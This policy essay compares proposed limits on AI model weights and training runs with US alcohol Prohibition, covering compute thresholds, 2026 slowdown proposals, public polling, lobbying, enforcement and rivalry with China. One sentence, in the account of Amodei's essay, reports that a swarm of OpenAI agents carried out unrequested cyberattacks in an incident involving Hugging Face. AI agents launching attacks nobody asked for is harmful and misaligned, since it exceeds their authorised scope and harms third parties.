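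After release, officials could watch the places where people run large models. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding a 2.8-terabyte model takes at least 20 of them. Few people own that many, and most businesses rent from cloud companies, which are easy to find and have a lot to lose. People can run smaller models without cloud companies. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that scaring the big cloud companies away from Chinese models would drive start-ups to less reputable providers. Prohibition had a similar effect when the saloons closed and their customers moved to speakeasies.

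A limit on model weights would burden most people less than Prohibition did. A company that gave up an open model could usually rent a closed one, although it would pay more and might need months to switch. But access to a closed model can be cut off, and the US government has made that risk worse. After the June order against Anthropic, French president Emmanuel Macron warned that sudden cut-offs would hurt both the economies building on American AI and the companies selling it. A foreign business that fears another such order has good reason to download a Chinese model, because American officials can't switch it off.

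Businesses are therefore more likely to cooperate if they have a lawful alternative they trust. The Manhattan Institute proposes letting American developers cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law if they agree to publish capable open models on a regular schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. This resembles the licensing of liquor sellers after repeal, except that a state could revoke a bar's licence granted by mistake, while a model approved by mistake cannot be recalled once it is published.

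## Limits on training runs, and who supports or opposes them

A limit on training runs would take effect before there are any weights to copy or steal. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* reports that over a thousand people signed it at first, including well-known technology executives. Many thousands joined later. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. No leading developer stopped, and no government imposed one.

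### How a compute threshold works

Several governments have set rules for AI training runs above a compute threshold, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations). In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act adds safety duties for general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and a California law of 2025 requires the largest developers of models above 10^26 FLOP to publish their safety plans. None of these rules forbids a run of any size. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, published a draft treaty that would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that GPT-4 would probably have exceeded.

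A developer can estimate the size of a run in advance with a rule of thumb:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) takes about 10^26 FLOP, if the model uses all its parameters on every token. Regulators like this measure because it is available before the run starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until its developer has trained it. A run of that size is also hard to hide, because 30,000 H100 chips would need about 96 days to complete it if each performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice.

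The threshold becomes less useful as developers find more efficient methods. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a result that took 10^26 FLOP will take about 3.7 × 10^24 (10^26 ÷ 3³) three years later. The table shows the equipment needed to get the same result in a 96-day run, at $25,000 a chip.

| Years later | FLOP needed | H100 chips | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 30,000 | $750 million |
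| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,000 | $250 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,300 | $83 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 | $28 million |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 120 | $3 million |

A developer who stays just below a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will get 27 times as much out of each operation after three years. If lawmakers lower the threshold to keep the same abilities out of reach, the rule will soon cover start-ups and universities as well as the largest companies.

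A strict limit might slow improvements in efficiency, because researchers often need large runs to test new methods and investors would have less reason to pay for them. But developers can get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, which a threshold on training does not cover.

The Volstead Act's 0.5% limit surprised many people by covering beer. That happened only once, because a 0.5% drink was as strong in 1933 as in 1920 and the limit never had to fall. Regulators who kept lowering a compute threshold could surprise a new group every year. A university laboratory that had supported a rule for a few giant companies might find five years later that it needed a licence for its own work.

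Lawmakers could reduce this problem by publishing a schedule of cuts at the start. Acemoglu and Jackson's model also suggests that people obey a strict limit more readily when it is phased in through small steps. Even a very low threshold would take less from the public than the Volstead Act did, since people could keep using the AI models they already had.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wanted the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, but they did not ask for a pause. Carlsmith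 (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls the ability to hold AI back when safety requires it "capability restraint". One signatory of the letter warned that a badly designed scheme could make things worse.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the 2023 proposal had made little sense at the time. Models were then too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that safety researchers needed to study, so the researchers could not have used six extra months well. He thought a delay of a year or two would now be valuable, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

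Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and Anthropic committed to this. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, which might require antitrust exemptions, as NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains. His last proposed step was an agreement with authoritarian governments, especially China's, with safeguards against cheating.

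OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models that same month. In its November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, the company said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other companies were following comparable standards. Like Levi's taxpayers, AI companies may cooperate more willingly if they expect others to do the same, and a law could give them that confidence.

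Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). In late September, however, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Like the temperance pledges of the 1830s, it depends on its signers keeping their word.

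On November 30 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which called for a federal law. He still thought stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His law would require risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that regulators could block the training of models above certain levels of ability if their safeguards had not kept up.

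Anthropic also postponed the main training run for its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and began a trial waiting period of 14 days. These steps probably gained little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay will hold back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. A 14-day waiting period, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These are central estimates from a model his own group built, with wide ranges.

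OpenAI's statement appeared a few hours after Amodei's essay. It proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence, and suggested using perplexity, alongside other tests, to decide when a model needs further safeguards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, and a better model has a lower score. In general,

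perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

A limit on perplexity would not weaken as training became more efficient, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not how much computation was used to train it. But a developer learns the score only once training is under way, and later training can add dangerous skills without improving the score much. Companies would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

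These proposals had not become law by December 2026. The US and Chinese governments had refused to slow AI through regulation, as Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reported in November.

### How firm public support is

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults polled on September 24–28 said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% said it was developing too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 points. About eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

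In an October poll of more than 2,500 people by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Most Republicans and most Democrats also thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*.

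These majorities are about as large as those that approved state liquor bans in the 1910s, which ranged from 52% to 76%. But those voters approved a specific law, while a person who says that AI is developing too fast has not agreed to any particular limit. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. These respondents may resemble the 41% of *Literary Digest* respondents who wanted light wine and beer in 1922. A government that used their answers to justify a complete halt would repeat the drys' mistake of treating support for some limits as support for a total ban.

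Most people with strong feelings about AI are critical of it. In the October poll, 17% called AI "extremely" bad for society, and only 2% called it extremely good. A third saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction. Yet half of respondents said AI was good for them personally, and 49% said it was bad. The poll implies that at least 8% think AI is bad for society but not for them. There was a similar split over alcohol, when some men voted to close the saloons but ordered whiskey by mail.

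AP-NORC's question about speed did not mention the drawbacks of a slowdown. About half of respondents to the same poll rated promoting innovation as highly important, and slightly fewer said so about competing with China, so Trump's main argument does not seem to persuade most people. But respondents rated each goal separately, and the pollsters did not ask which one they would give up. Brookings warned in 2023 that a moratorium would delay progress in medicine, education and legal help. Pollsters could better test support for a slowdown by asking people whether they would accept later cures for disease in return for a safer pace.

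Support for limits on training runs might also last longer than support for Prohibition did in the 1920s, because the harms would be harder to see. In García-Jimeno's model, voters turned against Prohibition as they saw murders rise. Voters could not see a medicine that a limit kept from being developed or a disaster that it prevented, so neither side would get much clear evidence. Falling share prices and lost jobs at AI companies would be much easier to notice, though.

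It is also uncertain whether people will base their votes on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. With neither party clearly ahead on AI, a bloc of single-issue voters could decide many close elections, as the Anti-Saloon League's did. The 17% who think AI is extremely bad for society would be a large enough bloc, but the polls do not show that they would vote on that issue alone.

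Data centres have become the most practical AI issue for voters. About two-thirds of respondents in the October poll opposed building new ones, including 76% of Democrats and about half of Republicans. Before the midterm elections, some Republican candidates distanced themselves from Trump's support for data centres. Local bans could work rather like local option, which spread from dry counties to dry states. But someone who objects to a data centre's electricity use may not care how large a model its owner trains there, and a company facing a ban in one county can build in another.

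### The organised opposition

Opponents of strict limits are well funded. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic responded in February 2026 by giving $20 million to a group that supports stricter rules. Brewers also spent heavily to fight Prohibition and lost, but they faced the Anti-Saloon League, and supporters of AI limits do not yet have a comparable organisation.

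Companies have also shaped how lawmakers think about AI regulation. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses, most of them from the technology industry. Participants described rival approaches to regulation as anything from unworkable to anti-American. The study does not show whether these arguments changed any votes.

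The companies now disagree, and some have taken conflicting positions. Brockman signed OpenAI's November statement supporting limits after helping to fund the campaign against strict rules. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Its new shareholders could lose money if it slows down while other companies do not. A law that bound every company would protect them from that, and it might also protect Anthropic's lead over smaller competitors. Anthropic therefore has commercial reasons to prefer a law to slowing down alone, though Amodei's proposals may still be sound.

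Enforcement would need real cooperation from these companies, because outsiders cannot easily tell what a training run is for. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that they will give it. He thinks a reluctant company could write a risk assessment that meets the legal requirements but reveals little. He also believes that the evaluators already working inside companies have less access than employees do, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. Prohibition agents faced a similar problem when a barman said he sold only near beer, but they could check his claim by testing the beer.

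States might cooperate more readily than they did during Prohibition. In 2025 some federal politicians even tried to stop them from regulating AI. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and let states go further. Companies would then face several sets of rules, but states could still enforce theirs if the federal agency were weak.

### Raids and police states

Brookings compared a moratorium with Prohibition soon after the 2023 letter. It said the government was "clearly not going to start engaging in prohibition-era-style raids" on companies suspected of unauthorised training. Officials would therefore have to ask companies to certify that they were complying, without a complete list of companies to ask. Brookings thought violations would be nearly impossible to detect unless a whistleblower came forward. Data and computing power are easy to get and have countless lawful uses, unlike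 uranium and centrifuges, which are rare and have few uses.

This objection is much weaker for the largest runs than for small ones. A run on 30,000 chips is more like a brewery than a still in an apartment, because it requires a large building, a lot of electricity and chips from a handful of suppliers. Inspectors could find most of these sites, but they would also need to know what the chips were doing, because a company could split a run between data centres or describe it as ordinary work for customers.

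Whistleblowers may also be more common than Brookings assumed. A speakeasy's customers did not want to report it, but over a thousand AI employees have publicly asked for the means to slow their own industry. Some of them would probably report a secret run, though others own shares that would lose value if they reported one.

As training takes fewer chips, Brookings' objection grows stronger. A group that needs only 120 chips can fit them in a small room, and finding them would take the kind of searches that made Prohibition unpopular. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a single H100 could do the work of today's 30,000 after about nine and a half years. Nobody knows whether the improvement will last that long.

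Some people therefore expect a long pause to require extreme measures. The writer Matthew Barnett has argued that an indefinite pause would probably need a worldwide police state. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, fears that a global government strong enough to enforce a ban could become a permanent tyranny. They imagine a future where research has moved to countries with loose rules and an ordinary computer can run, or even train, a dangerous model.

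Opponents of this view reply that ordinary regulation has often held back a technology. American utilities started almost no new nuclear reactors for decades after the late 1970s, partly because safety rules had made them so expensive, and this happened without the country becoming a police state. Investors and talented researchers leave a field with no future, which slows progress further. This is a good argument about what a government can do at home, but it is less convincing for AI as a whole, because utilities could burn coal and gas instead and other countries kept building reactors. The Soviet Union also signed a treaty against biological weapons and went on developing them in secret.

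Prohibition gives limited support to fears of a police state. Officials policed people with little influence harshly, but in the big cities they mostly neglected enforcement. If a training limit lost public support, American officials would probably be more likely to neglect it than to search every home. A limit needed for only a few years, while safety research catches up, would also require much less force than a permanent one.

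A short limit creates what Brookings calls the "what next" problem. As a six-month pause neared its end, some people would want to extend it, some to drop it and some to replace it, so companies could not plan. The Eighteenth Amendment avoided this uncertainty, but only because it was very hard to correct. A possible compromise is to set checkpoints, where a company could continue once it had shown that a model met certain safety conditions. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, because the science of judging a model's safety is still poor.

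### Rivals abroad

Competition with foreign rivals has no parallel in the alcohol case. Canadian whiskey undermined the ban, but drinking less did not put the United States at a disadvantage to Canada. A country that limits its own training runs may fall behind one that does not, which could be serious if advanced AI brings military power.

Supporters of a slowdown have several answers. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. This is plausible as long as Chinese developers mainly follow American ones, but the effect would shrink as they caught up. Amodei wants to keep the controls on chip exports so that the United States has time to be careful. Lifland thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years, much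 longer than the American lead will last, and that an agreement with China is therefore probably necessary. He would pause American research at once to show Beijing that the United States was serious. If China still insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed.

The early history of nuclear weapons is a better guide to such an agreement than Prohibition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from this history. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which all countries would have handed dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The Soviet Union refused, and one explanation is that it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The two powers later agreed on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, once each could destroy the other and both gained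 from limiting the number of nuclear states.

China could object to a training limit on similar grounds. The United States would be asking it to stop training larger models while denying it the best chips, and American companies would still have the strongest models when the pause began. Even if China agreed, each government would worry that the other was training in secret. A state that ignored Prohibition mostly harmed the ban's reputation, but a government that secretly broke an AI treaty might gain a lead that the others could not close.

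In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that manufacturers stop making chips that can train new AI models. For about ten years, chipmakers would make only "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but lack some of the operations that training needs. Nautilus interviewed two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley. Under the proposal, the public would keep its AI services, and chip companies would still have something to sell. Checking a few factories is also much easier than checking every data centre.

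An inference-only chip is a little like near beer, but it would be easier to check because an inspector could examine its design before the factory made it. Governments would also have to monitor or retire the millions of chips already in use that can train models, which are like the liquor in people's cellars in January 1920. This stock would shrink as old chips failed. The plan would still depend on China not building its own factories for ordinary chips, and on training not becoming so efficient that the old chips were enough.
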